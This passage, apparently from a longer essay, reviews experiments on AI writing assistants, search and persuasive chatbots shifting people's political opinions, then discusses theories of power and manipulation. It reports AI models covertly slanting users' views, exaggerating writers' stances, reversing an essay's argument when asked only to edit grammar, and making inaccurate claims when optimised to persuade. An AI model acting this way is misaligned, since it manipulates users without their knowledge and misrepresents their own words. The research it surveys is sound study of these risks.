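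In the interviews, people described starting to form a sentence and then seeing one suggested on the screen. They then considered whether they agreed with it instead of working out what they thought. Some accepted any suggestion that didn't contradict their views. They changed a word or added their own experience, but usually kept the suggestion's main idea. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news and harassment, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Others rejected the suggestions and argued against them, but were still writing about a topic the model had raised. Most felt in control throughout because they could delete the words.

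The recorded sessions fit this account. The median participant with an assistant took a quarter of the post from it but finished only about 10% sooner, and people spent at least 37 seconds of the session reading suggestions. Bhat and colleagues sorted the writing into 20 topics and found that seeing a suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about it by 3.97 (95% interval 3.65 to 4.23). If 20% of people would otherwise have mentioned addiction, about 50% would do so after a suggestion. The factor was 1.65 when only the words people typed themselves were counted.

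Both factors probably overstate the model's influence. The model continues whatever a person has written, so someone who starts by writing about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Both groups also covered a narrower range of topics.

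This is evidence about the second face of power as well as the third, because the assistant affected which considerations entered the argument. Nobody asked the writers afterwards to list the benefits and harms of social media from memory, which would have shown whether they had also stopped thinking of the missing topics.

### School tests, the death penalty and fracking

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two preregistered follow-up experiments on 2,582 people. Four of the researchers had also worked on the earlier study. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

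| | School-test experiment | Four-topic experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Topic | Standardized testing in education | The death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Slant | For testing | Liberal or conservative, depending on the topic |
| Comparison | People who wrote unaided, and people who read the model's arguments in a list before writing | People who wrote unaided, and each person's own opinion weeks earlier |
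| Warnings | None | Before writing for some people, straight afterwards for others |

In the school-test experiment, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its side, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the same figure without limiting it to one experiment. Neither account includes a confidence interval or the spread of the answers. The effect would be almost 0.4 standard deviations if the standard deviation was 1.2 points, and about 0.3 if it was 1.5. Either would be larger than the effect of about 0.2 that Jakesch and colleagues found.

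Reading the arguments in a list shifted opinions less than writing with the assistant did, so new arguments can't be the whole explanation. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people putting the slanted views into their own writing. Their earlier preprint, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, claimed only that the added information doesn't fully explain the effect, and the comparison doesn't really support more than that. People saw the list all at once before they started writing, while the suggestions appeared one at a time, fitted to the sentence, when the writer was looking for something to say. People may have paid more attention to the suggestions for that reason alone. Showing the same suggestions at the same pace to people who were only reading somebody else's essay would help to separate the effect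 of attention from the effect of writing.

About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. This doesn't rule out self-persuasion, because they could have written the suggested ideas in their own words, as Bhat and colleagues' participants often did. The group was also self-selected and probably included many opponents of testing, since people in the social-media experiment accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant. That would make a shift towards testing harder to detect.

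The four-topic experiment measured people's opinions before they wrote, which Jakesch and colleagues had not done. People who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side, while people who wrote unaided didn't move. Many Americans already have a view on some of the topics, such as the death penalty.

Participants again showed little awareness of being influenced. According to Science News, roughly three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", though the phrase is ambiguous in the same way as before. Dolan reports that most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

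Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who co-wrote both studies, told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. At the 10-point shift found in the social-media experiment, that would require about 200,000 Pennsylvanians to write about the candidates with a slanted assistant, and those who changed their minds to keep their new opinions until polling day. The experiments measured people's opinions on issues within minutes of the writing task and did not measure votes.

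### Warnings before and after

In the four-topic experiment, the researchers told some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in opinion. Science News compares the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but according to the paper's abstract, the warnings were about the assistant's bias, which makes their failure more surprising.

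Alerts on search pages worked better, especially when every result had its own label. This is possibly because a reader who sees a label on a search result can choose a different article, while a writer who knows her assistant is biased still sees the same suggestions as she writes. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, wonders whether a warning would have to appear beside each suggestion to work.

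The study could have missed a real reduction. If the 1,097 participants were split evenly among four groups (no assistant, assistant without a warning, assistant with a warning before, and assistant with an explanation after), each group had about 274 people, and a simple comparison of two groups has a margin of error of roughly 0.17 standard deviations. A warning that cut the shift from 0.3 to 0.2 standard deviations could easily go undetected, although adjusting for baseline opinions would narrow the margin.

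Warnings also failed to make writers more careful with the AI's text. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had some writers click through a notice about how AI changes writing, for example that it tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. These writers edited the AI's paragraphs no more often than the others did, and were just as likely to prefer them to their own. The researchers suspect that people accept some distortion in return for clearer prose.

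### The slant of assistants without hidden instructions

In the studies so far, researchers chose the slant. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tested which slants models have by default. It combined 212 political issues with 1,000 request wordings from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", and ran every combination through eight models in late 2024. GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its texts on 180 of the issues. It was neutral on 69 of these and for or against on 111. A consistent stance isn't always a fault, since few people would want a balanced essay on domestic violence.

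The social-media question is one of the issues on which GPT-4o-mini was most reliably neutral, so without the hidden instructions, an assistant built on it might have had no slant for Jakesch and colleagues to measure. On the death penalty, however, texts against outnumbered texts in favour by 47 to 51 percentage points in the four models compared, while Democratic voters on a polling website opposed it by only 4 points. On 17 of the 20 issues with such polling data, the models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. The voters were volunteers, and the 20 issues may not be typical.

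The models also had very similar leans, so a writer who switched assistants would rarely encounter a different one. The main exceptions were on Chinese politics, where Qwen, the only model developed mainly in China, was less critical than the others.

The *IssueBench* prompts requested whole texts and gave no sign of what the user thought. An assistant that completes sentences can use the writer's own words, and GPT-3 tended to follow them until the researchers intervened. Such an assistant's default lean may therefore be weaker than *IssueBench* suggests, at least once the writer has taken a side.

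When a model does know the writer's side, it tends to exaggerate the writer's view. In their main study, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults for their opinions on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from each person's rating, notes or draft. Participants could edit the paragraph until it reflected their view, but they edited it only 23% of the time. Readers who didn't know about the AI rated participants 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident, based on these paragraphs than based on the participants' own writing.

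Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance made no significant difference. Generating several versions and picking the one with the least predicted distortion cut the exaggeration by more than half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's paragraph to their own fell from 59% to 49%, so a company that wants people to like its assistant has a reason to leave the exaggeration in. The study didn't measure whether the writers' opinions became more extreme afterwards, as self-persuasion would predict.

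Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a shift towards neutrality instead. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a model. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral. But people chose how much to use the model, and those without a firm opinion may have used it most. The result also needn't conflict with the exaggeration, because the model may strengthen an opinion the writer supplies but fall back on its default, which is neutral on many issues, when given only the question.

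A language model can change a writer's argument even when asked only to correct grammar. In an essay from an older collection, a student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. When a Claude model was told to edit just the grammar, it wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and dropped the "perhaps".

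### The nearest match to the third face

A searcher who changes her mind can point to the article that persuaded her, but after writing with a slanted assistant, the café owner has only her own letter, with her own examples in it. She may sincerely believe that the argument was hers, and even that she had held that view all along. The experiments with writing assistants come closer to the third face of power than those on rankings, feeds or summaries, because participants were randomly assigned, stated opinions changed, and most participants reported no bias and no influence.

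One way to test whether an opinion is really a person's own is to see whether she keeps it after learning how she came by it. Unlike the other experiments, this one included such a test, and the people who learned afterwards that the suggestions had been slanted kept their opinions. However, they only learned about the slant and did not then use an assistant that leaned the other way.

It is not known how long the new opinions last, and the evidence from chatbot experiments is mixed. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found effects after about two weeks, but in just 47 people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that a shift of 12.9 percentage points had shrunk to 1.9 some months later. If the 10-point shift on social media shrank by the same proportion, about 1.5 points would remain. The effect of writing assistants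 might last longer, because people may hold on to arguments they wrote themselves and daily users get new suggestions before the old ones fade, but no experiment has tested either possibility yet.

The participants were also paid members of online panels who did not choose their topics. Most of what people write with an assistant is not about topics like the death penalty, and someone who cares enough about an issue to write to the council may have firmer views than someone paid $1.50 to write a post.

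No one checked whether the new opinions went against the writers' interests either. A parent who comes to favour standardized tests may be better or worse off, depending on what the tests do and what she wants for her children. In the four-topic experiment, the researchers surveyed people weeks before they wrote. They could have also asked them then what they wanted from energy policy, such as cheaper heating or cleaner water, and compared those goals with the side of the fracking debate each person ended up on.

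## Opinion change in conversation with chatbots

A chatbot can answer a person's objections, which a search result or a suggested sentence can't do. Suppose a group that wants the high street closed to cars puts a chatbot on its website to argue for the closure. A café owner types that her customers drive, and it replies with figures on how many shoppers arrive on foot. She knows throughout that it is meant to change her mind. If she instead asks a general-purpose chatbot to help the traders' association divide up its budget, and the developer has instructed it to favour one side in politics, she gets the help she asked for with a slant she doesn't know about.

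It is easy to treat both as one thing, "AI persuasion", but most of the large experiments cover only the first.

### Chatbots instructed to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model that argued for a set position, and rated it again. On average, the conversation moved ratings 9.4 points compared with a control group. This figure is the change in the average rating, for example from 50 to 59.4, not the share of people who changed sides.

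A written message can produce much of the effect of a conversation. Talking to GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, which works out to about 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation.

The researchers then tested what makes a model more persuasive. Giving it information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points, and using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Training for persuasion could add more. In one method, a second model was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone. The chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the second model picked the one it predicted would move the person most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly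 level with a much larger commercial one.

Of the eight instructions researchers gave the model, asking it to use facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Asking it to appeal to people's moral values shifted opinions less than the plain instruction did. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

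An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81% of the chatbots' claims accurate, but claims tended to be less accurate under the more persuasive settings. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of settings would shift people 15.9 points. The chatbot would make 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or six to seven claims, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition.

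False claims don't seem to persuade better than true ones. When researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The falsehoods may be a by-product of pushing a model to produce more claims.

### Conversations about candidates

People usually know more about a presidential candidate than about a policy they have just read. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, talking with the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points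 towards Kamala Harris on a rating scale, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* also covers a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The shifts in all four settings were substantially larger than is usual in studies of political advertising. However, the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot for several minutes, while people can see an advert without choosing to.

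Evidence about policy persuaded people more than arguments about a candidate's personality, according to Nature Asia (2025). In all three countries, the models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. The Spokesman-Review reports that the researchers used an AI tool to check the claims, so political bias in the tool could explain part of the gap. If the gap is real, the models produced it without being instructed to. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted by Nature Asia, note that models can spread uneven inaccuracies even when instructed to be truthful.

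### Debate champions and canvassers

A 10-point shift is hard to judge without knowing how far a skilled person could move opinions in the same kind of chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* makes that comparison in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

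| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | How far the AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations, but it produced no statistically significant improvement.

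The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Length and speed changed together, so the test can't show which mattered more.

The fourth experiment measured real behaviour, though with very little at stake, by letting each participant give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group, people gave about 21p more after talking to the AI and about 7p more after talking to a professional canvasser whose firm had raised money for the same charity.

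### What remains months later

Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. In the candidate experiments, about a third remained after more than a month. A third of the 3.9-point shift among Trump voters would be 1.3 points.

In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The follow-up reached 2,782 people, about two thirds of those who had discussed policies, between five and ten months after their conversations. When the researchers offered the donors a new £1 bonus four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave.

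Even a small effect that lasts for months suggests that some opinions changed, because people who only wanted to please the researchers would have little reason to repeat the same answer most of a year later. We don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the larger effect.

### Chatbots that lean while they help

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied the second case in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They gave 299 Democrats and Republicans two tasks to complete with help from GPT-3.5. Hidden text added to each message made the model lean liberal for some people and conservative for others, while a control group got a neutral version. None of the participants knew that the model might be biased.

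In the first task, people learned about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. Most began by asking what the topic was, as they might with a search engine. On topics that conservatives tend to support, Democrats who used the conservative model became more favourable than Democrats who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal model became less favourable. Republicans who used the conservative model barely differed from the control group, perhaps because they already agreed. The title of an experiment with 1,968 people, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, suggests another possible reason, although Democrats who used the liberal model did move further in their own direction.

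On the liberal topics, the neutral model moved members of both parties to the left, and the liberal model had no additional effect. A model without a hidden slant can therefore still influence opinions.

In the second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four public services. They proposed a budget, got the model's feedback, discussed it and submitted a final version. The table shows the average change in each service's share, in percentage points, when the model had a political bias against the participant's party.

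| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Compared with the neutral model, the changes were clear for education in both parties, for veterans among Democrats, and for public safety among Republicans. The other changes could be due to chance.

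The budget task made people trade services off against each other, so the shifts in their allocations reflect priorities as well as opinions. This is close to agenda-setting in McCombs and Shaw's sense, since people came to treat some needs as more pressing. The models seem to have shifted priorities mainly through emphasis. The conservative and liberal models used similar persuasion techniques, but the conservative one talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. The task can't show whether anything dropped off the agenda, because the researchers had fixed the four services in advance.

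Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, asked 336 people to decide on American defence spending. Chatbots that framed the issue in terms of particular values changed the budgets people chose, compared with a neutral chatbot.

In Fisher and colleagues' study, about 54% of the people who used a slanted model recognised that it was biased. They seem to have shifted as much as those who didn't. As in the search experiments, noticing the bias wasn't randomly assigned, and only about 50 people in each party noticed it, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference. The researchers measured opinions and budgets only immediately after the conversations.

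### Ordinary chatbots

Fisher and colleagues built the slant themselves, whereas *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), by Potter and colleagues, examined one that nobody had asked for. Models of that time leaned towards Joe Biden when they discussed him and Donald Trump. Biden supporters and neutral voters tended to move further towards Biden when the replies were more favourable to him, while Trump supporters tended to lose some of their support for Trump when the replies were only subtly pro-Biden. These are correlations, and a Trump supporter who was already wavering may have asked different questions and so got different replies.

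Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, separated the effect of a model's own political lean from the effect of telling it to argue. They first measured the lean of 43 models using policy questions from a large American voter survey. For each of four topics (gun control, immigration, policing and taxes), they then picked models from the liberal and conservative ends of the range. In the experiment, 1,523 Americans discussed proposals on these topics with the models for three minutes each and said whether they supported the proposals. Sometimes the model was told to argue its side, and sometimes only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

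The instruction to argue moved answers 10.6 percentage points further towards the model's side. These points are shares of people choosing a side, so the match with the 10.6 points for fact-based arguments in Hackenburg and colleagues' study is a coincidence. Without the instruction, the effect was −0.2 points. Converting its confidence interval from odds to points at the same rate gives an upper limit of roughly 1.4 points.

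This is reassuring about the products people use, but it doesn't show that people resist an unprompted slant, because the models may not have expressed one. Their measured positions came from one-word answers to survey questions, and the models are less partisan in normal conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues replayed political questions from 1,019 real ChatGPT conversations and had three other models judge the replies. On the 883 questions where all three gave valid judgments, the majority rated 79.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies neutral, 17.6% liberal and 2.8% conservative. Of Mistral Large 3's replies, 29.6% were rated liberal and 6.0% conservative. The judges often disagreed, so these percentages are rough.

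Another experiment did find an effect from ordinary answers. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that popular chatbots' summaries of historical events, written in response to simple queries, shifted people's social and political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the answers were factually accurate and the questions neutral. The two results are compatible if people hold opinions less firmly about an event they barely remember than about gun control. The Yale result also shows that checking facts isn't enough to find a slant, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still favor one side through the facts it includes.

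### Reasons a person can check

The campaign group's chatbot is a poor example of the third face of power. The café owner knows what the group wants her to believe. She can look up the chatbot's figures, ask her neighbours or close the chat, and if she remains opposed, her conflict with the group is visible. Participants in the candidate experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, describes the democratic ideal as people changing their minds through the "unforced force of the better argument". If this kind of persuasion counted as the third face, every honest conversation that changed somebody's mind would count too.

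The slanted budget adviser is a stronger candidate. The café owner asked for help and has no reason to treat the advice as advocacy. If she moves money from one purpose to another, she will probably regard the new priorities as her own. This is close to what Bachrach and Baratz call manipulation, because she doesn't recognise where the demand comes from.

But open argument can also be partly covert, for three reasons. The first is that people can't check so many claims as they hear them. Thirty-seven claims in a 14-minute conversation is one every 23 seconds, and the café owner would need more than an hour to check them all at two minutes each. Argyle points out that the ideal works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. The second is that people may not notice false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's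 claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The third is that people may not know what they are talking to or what instructions it follows. Participants in that study didn't know whether their partner was a person or a machine. Even someone who knows that a chatbot is arguing for the closure may not know that it chooses, from twelve possible replies, the one expected to persuade her most.

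The objection to the number of claims a chatbot makes is the weakest of these. Even when there are many claims, the café owner can see who is making them and what she is being asked to accept, and she can refuse to be rushed. A false figure that she can't recognize as false is more serious, because she thinks she is accepting evidence. Hidden instructions matter most when they conceal whom the chatbot is working for. If they only tell it to use more facts, they are hard to distinguish from a debater's preparation.

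Telling people more about the persuader can help show how much opinion change depends on concealment. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) showed some participants a general warning before the conversation. In its second study, another group also learned the model's specific motives. According to the title, the light-touch intervention helps. If people shift less once they know the motive, part of the original shift depended on their not knowing it. But a warning can also make people dismiss sound reasons along with bad ones.

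At the end, Fisher and colleagues told participants about the possible bias and offered to let them withdraw from the study. None withdrew, and the researchers didn't ask them to divide the budget again.

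## When influence counts as power, and whose power it is

Fisher and colleagues wrote the hidden instruction in their budget experiment themselves, so the source of the slant was clear. The conservative tilt of X's feed is harder to trace, because no one has shown that anyone at the company intended it. Whether an unintended tilt would count as power depends partly on the definition of power, which political theorists dispute.

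### Effects that nobody intended

*Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2012) is a dialogue on this question. Both writers reject the idea that power consists only of deliberate acts. For Lukes, an agent's power includes unintended effects and the effects of failing to act, because we often hold people responsible for both. But he does require an identifiable person or organisation that could have changed the outcome by acting differently.

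Their main example is housing in older American cities. A landlord who turns away black tenants has power over them. So does an official who could challenge zoning rules against cheap flats but doesn't, even if she has never seen the rules as a problem. But when thousands of families each move to the suburbs for their own reasons, and the city loses their taxes, Lukes calls the result structural rather than a case of power.

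Hayward thinks this leaves out too much. The move to the suburbs depended on laws and public spending that people had chosen and could change. She sees power wherever a social constraint is significant, unequal and remediable, whether or not anyone is to blame. From the 1930s, the Federal Housing Administration guaranteed loans to white buyers on condition that they bought in racially exclusive areas. The agency no longer discriminates, but its policy gave white homeowners an interest in protecting the value of those houses. By pursuing that interest, they keep segregation going.

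An engagement ranker meets Lukes's test more easily than the suburbs do, because one company sets the objective and can change it. Meta did so in 2020, when it temporarily made untrustworthy news less visible. A company could still say it didn't know its feed was tilted, but that excuse gets weaker once outsiders have measured the tilt. If X's feed still has the tilt that Gauthier and colleagues found, leaving it there is now a failure to act.

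The company might also say that competition leaves it no choice, since users would leave a less engaging feed. Lukes accepts that an agent who can't act otherwise has no power and only passes on the demands of the structure, but he is wary of the excuse. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that the constitution made state and local officials the first responders. A Michigan sheriff ignored his governor's plea to wait for a formal request. Lukes concludes that it takes judgement to decide where constraint ends and choice begins. For feeds, measurements can inform that judgement. The altered feeds that Stray and colleagues tested only slightly changed how long people spent on each platform, so these companies seem to have had some room to choose.

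Hayward argues in *On structural power* that institutionalised norms create incentives, which people then absorb as motives of their own. If the campaigner against the street closure learns that only her furious posts get noticed, after a year she may write furiously out of habit, and so may her opponents. Nobody at the company told them to, but the ranker now has angrier posts to sort for the café owner. The feed experiments would mostly miss this effect, because changing one person's feed leaves everybody else's writing as it was.

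Bates (2010), in *Re-structuring Power*, criticises how both of them understand structure and argues that some real cases don't fit one or other of their accounts. Engagement ranking may be such a case, because a company chose the objective but the effects also depend on the habits of millions of people who aren't accountable to anyone.

### The company, the users, outsiders or the system

The philosopher Seth Lazar calls feeds, search engines and chatbots "algorithmic intermediaries", go-betweens that monitor the communication they carry and change it as it happens. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) argues that a person's relation with a bot is, so far, really a relation with the people who designed or deployed it, which implies that the power always belongs to a person or an organisation.

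Lazar (2024), however, suggests in *Automatic Authorities* that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and isn't under the effective control of another agent. A program that applies fixed rules is only a tool, but a system that has learned its own rules, and works too fast and on too large a scale for its makers to control, may hold power itself. He considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases, and says they needn't be conscious or morally responsible to hold power. The two texts are hard to reconcile, since *Automatic Authorities* also defines power as a social relation between agents.

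Today's chatbots are least likely to meet the condition about control, because developers can retrain or withdraw them. Researchers can test this condition by trying to change a chatbot's behavior and checking whether it changes, but the result depends on the method they use. Röttger and colleagues reduced the exaggeration in AI-written opinions by choosing among several versions, but instructing the model did not reduce it. A developer that had tried only the instruction might have wrongly concluded that it could not control the exaggeration.

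| Possible holder | Source of its influence | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The company | It sets the objective | Change the objective but keep the same posts and users |
| Outsiders who game the ranking | They write material to suit the ranker | Remove that material and rank the rest again |
| Users | The ranker learns from their reactions | Train the same ranker on different users |
| The system | It has learned rules that nobody chose | Have its makers try to correct it, using every method they have |

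The experiment on X couldn't separate the effects of the company's objective, the users' past behaviour and any gaming, because turning on the algorithm introduced all three at once. Even a better experiment might not divide the responsibility neatly among them. Suppose researchers count how many of the top ten posts in the café owner's feed oppose the street closure, under two objectives and with two sets of users.

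| Objective | Trained on her town's users | Trained on the next town's users |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reactions | 7 | 5 |
| Readers' ratings of usefulness | 5 | 5 |

Changing either the objective or the users is enough to remove both of the extra opposing posts. The tilt needs both causes, so it makes no sense to say that the company produced half of it.

Lukes's question about who could have acted otherwise can still be answered here, because the company could change the objective by itself. One user's clicks make almost no difference to what the ranker learns, and users have no way of deciding anything together. Lazar calls such a set of people an "aggregate" and accepts that aggregates can have power, but it is hard to see how anyone could hold this one to account.

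Outsiders can also choose to act differently, so they have power too, but it doesn't cancel the company's. If a car-park firm fills the web with articles written to rank well, it influences the café owner, and so does a search company that notices and does nothing. The same goes for a government whose state media end up in the training text of a foreign model. A researcher would need to trace the slant to the outsiders' material to establish that they have this power, and removing that material and running the ranking again helps to do this.

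### A capacity and its use

In the search experiments by Epstein and colleagues, the researchers ordered the pages themselves. The change in people's stated votes is therefore evidence of what search rankings can do, not of how search companies use them. The same limit applies to every experiment in which researchers wrote the slant, including those on AI summaries, writing assistants and persuasive chatbots.

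A slant in a search company's live results wouldn't be enough to show that the company had used a capacity to influence people. A researcher would also need to know how the people who saw those results would have answered with a different ranking, and whether the company could have supplied one. The capacity itself may be smaller outside the laboratory, where employees might leak the plan, users can turn to a rival engine, and regulators might step in. The experiments by Epstein and colleagues had none of these constraints. Powermeter gives better evidence of capacity because it rearranged real Google pages during people's own searches, though it measured only clicks.

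The experiment on X comes much closer to showing a company using power, because it studied the company's own feed. The clearest case of deliberate use is Google's decision to pay for contracts that made it the default search engine, but those contracts affected only which engine people used.

Whether an unused capacity matters depends on why one is studying power. Lukes uses Peter Morriss's distinction between practical, moral and evaluative reasons for doing so. For practical purposes, it is enough to know who has the capacity, as when the CIA, in Brian Barry's example, needs to know whom to bribe. A legislator who wants to limit what search companies could do to an election needn't wait until one of them tries. But blaming a company for swinging an election requires evidence that it did so.

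Lazar suggests judging how serious a case of power is by the size of its effect on each person, how much of that person's life it covers, and how many people one agent can affect. A small effect on each person can add up, for instance when an electorate is almost evenly split. Dahl had seen no valid way to combine such dimensions into a single scale, and Lazar doesn't offer one. A chatbot that changes one lonely person's whole outlook and a feed that slightly shifts a nation's priorities are both serious by Lazar's criteria, but the criteria don't establish which is more serious.

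### Who decides what people really want?

Lukes recalls that critics of the third face of power called the idea of real interests unscientific, arrogantly paternalist or crypto-Marxist. As he restates it in *Nobody to Shoot?*, the third face involves two claims: that people would have thought and acted differently without the influence, and that they would have done so in line with their real interests.

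Experiments can show that an influence changed what people think, because a control group shows what they think without it, but they don't show that the change went against people's real interests. People who never used the slanted writing assistant may be just as wrong about fracking as those who did. To say which group's opinions are closer to its real interests, a researcher needs a view about what is good for them, and the critics object to researchers making that judgment.

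A researcher who sets aside people's interests and treats their stated preferences as final makes the value judgement that nobody may criticise how those preferences came about. *Power and Luck* (2012) objects to a similar move in rational choice theory, which models people as strategic actors. The paper argues that a narrow definition of power is just as value-laden as any other and closes off political questions that people have good reason to ask.

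The literature on online manipulation offers another way out, judging influence by its method rather than its result. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence that subverts another person's power to decide. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) adds that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. On this account, manipulation can lead to a good choice. If a chatbot gets the café owner onto a cheaper energy tariff by exploiting her fear of missing out without her realising, it has manipulated her even though she saves money. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can also cost people money, but they see the loss of autonomy as the deeper harm.

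Their definition doesn't fit every case in this field. A ranker may learn to show the café owner whatever makes her angry because she clicks on it, although nobody at the company knows this or has ever thought about her. The ranker exploits a weakness, but it is less clear that it "targets" one, since that word usually implies an aim. A search ranking can also be only partly hidden, because she can see the order of the results but not the reasons for it.

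A reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so a loss of autonomy has to be shown separately. To show it in these experiments, researchers would have to find out whether participants could still weigh their reasons and act on them, as well as whether they noticed a slant.

Two tests come closer to that without a theory of real interests. The first is whether people endorse the change after learning how it came about. The writers who kept their new opinions after Williams-Ceci and colleagues told them about the assistant's bias may have thought it over and agreed. But the assistant may also have changed the views they used to judge its influence. A researcher could avoid this problem by describing the method to people who hadn't been through it and asking whether they would want to keep an opinion formed that way. Another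 option is to let people try assistants that lean each way and then choose, much as the Bing trial did with search engines.

The other test is whether people could have found the opposing view. This can be measured by how many people reach it and how much effort it takes them. If 60% of searchers open an opposing article when it is second on the list and 5% do when it is twentieth, the ranking has made it much harder to find without hiding it. So a slanted order can constrain people even when, as on the mock search engine Kadoodle, everyone can open all 30 pages. Hayward makes a similar point about housing, where the fact that some poor residents find decent flats doesn't show that the others face no constraint. Gaps in an AI summary may be harder to overcome, because the reader has to suspect that something is missing before she can look for it.

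Someone raised to accept a bad arrangement might pass both tests. She could know how she formed her views, have every chance to read the other side, and still approve. Lukes cared most about this case, and a researcher who uses only the weaker tests would miss it.

### What editors could already do

Newspapers were choosing what people read long before search engines existed, which raises the question of how much of search engines' influence is new. The best measurement of the news media's influence comes from King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*. They spent nearly five years persuading 48 mostly small American news outlets to take part in trial runs or experiments, and 33 joined the main study.

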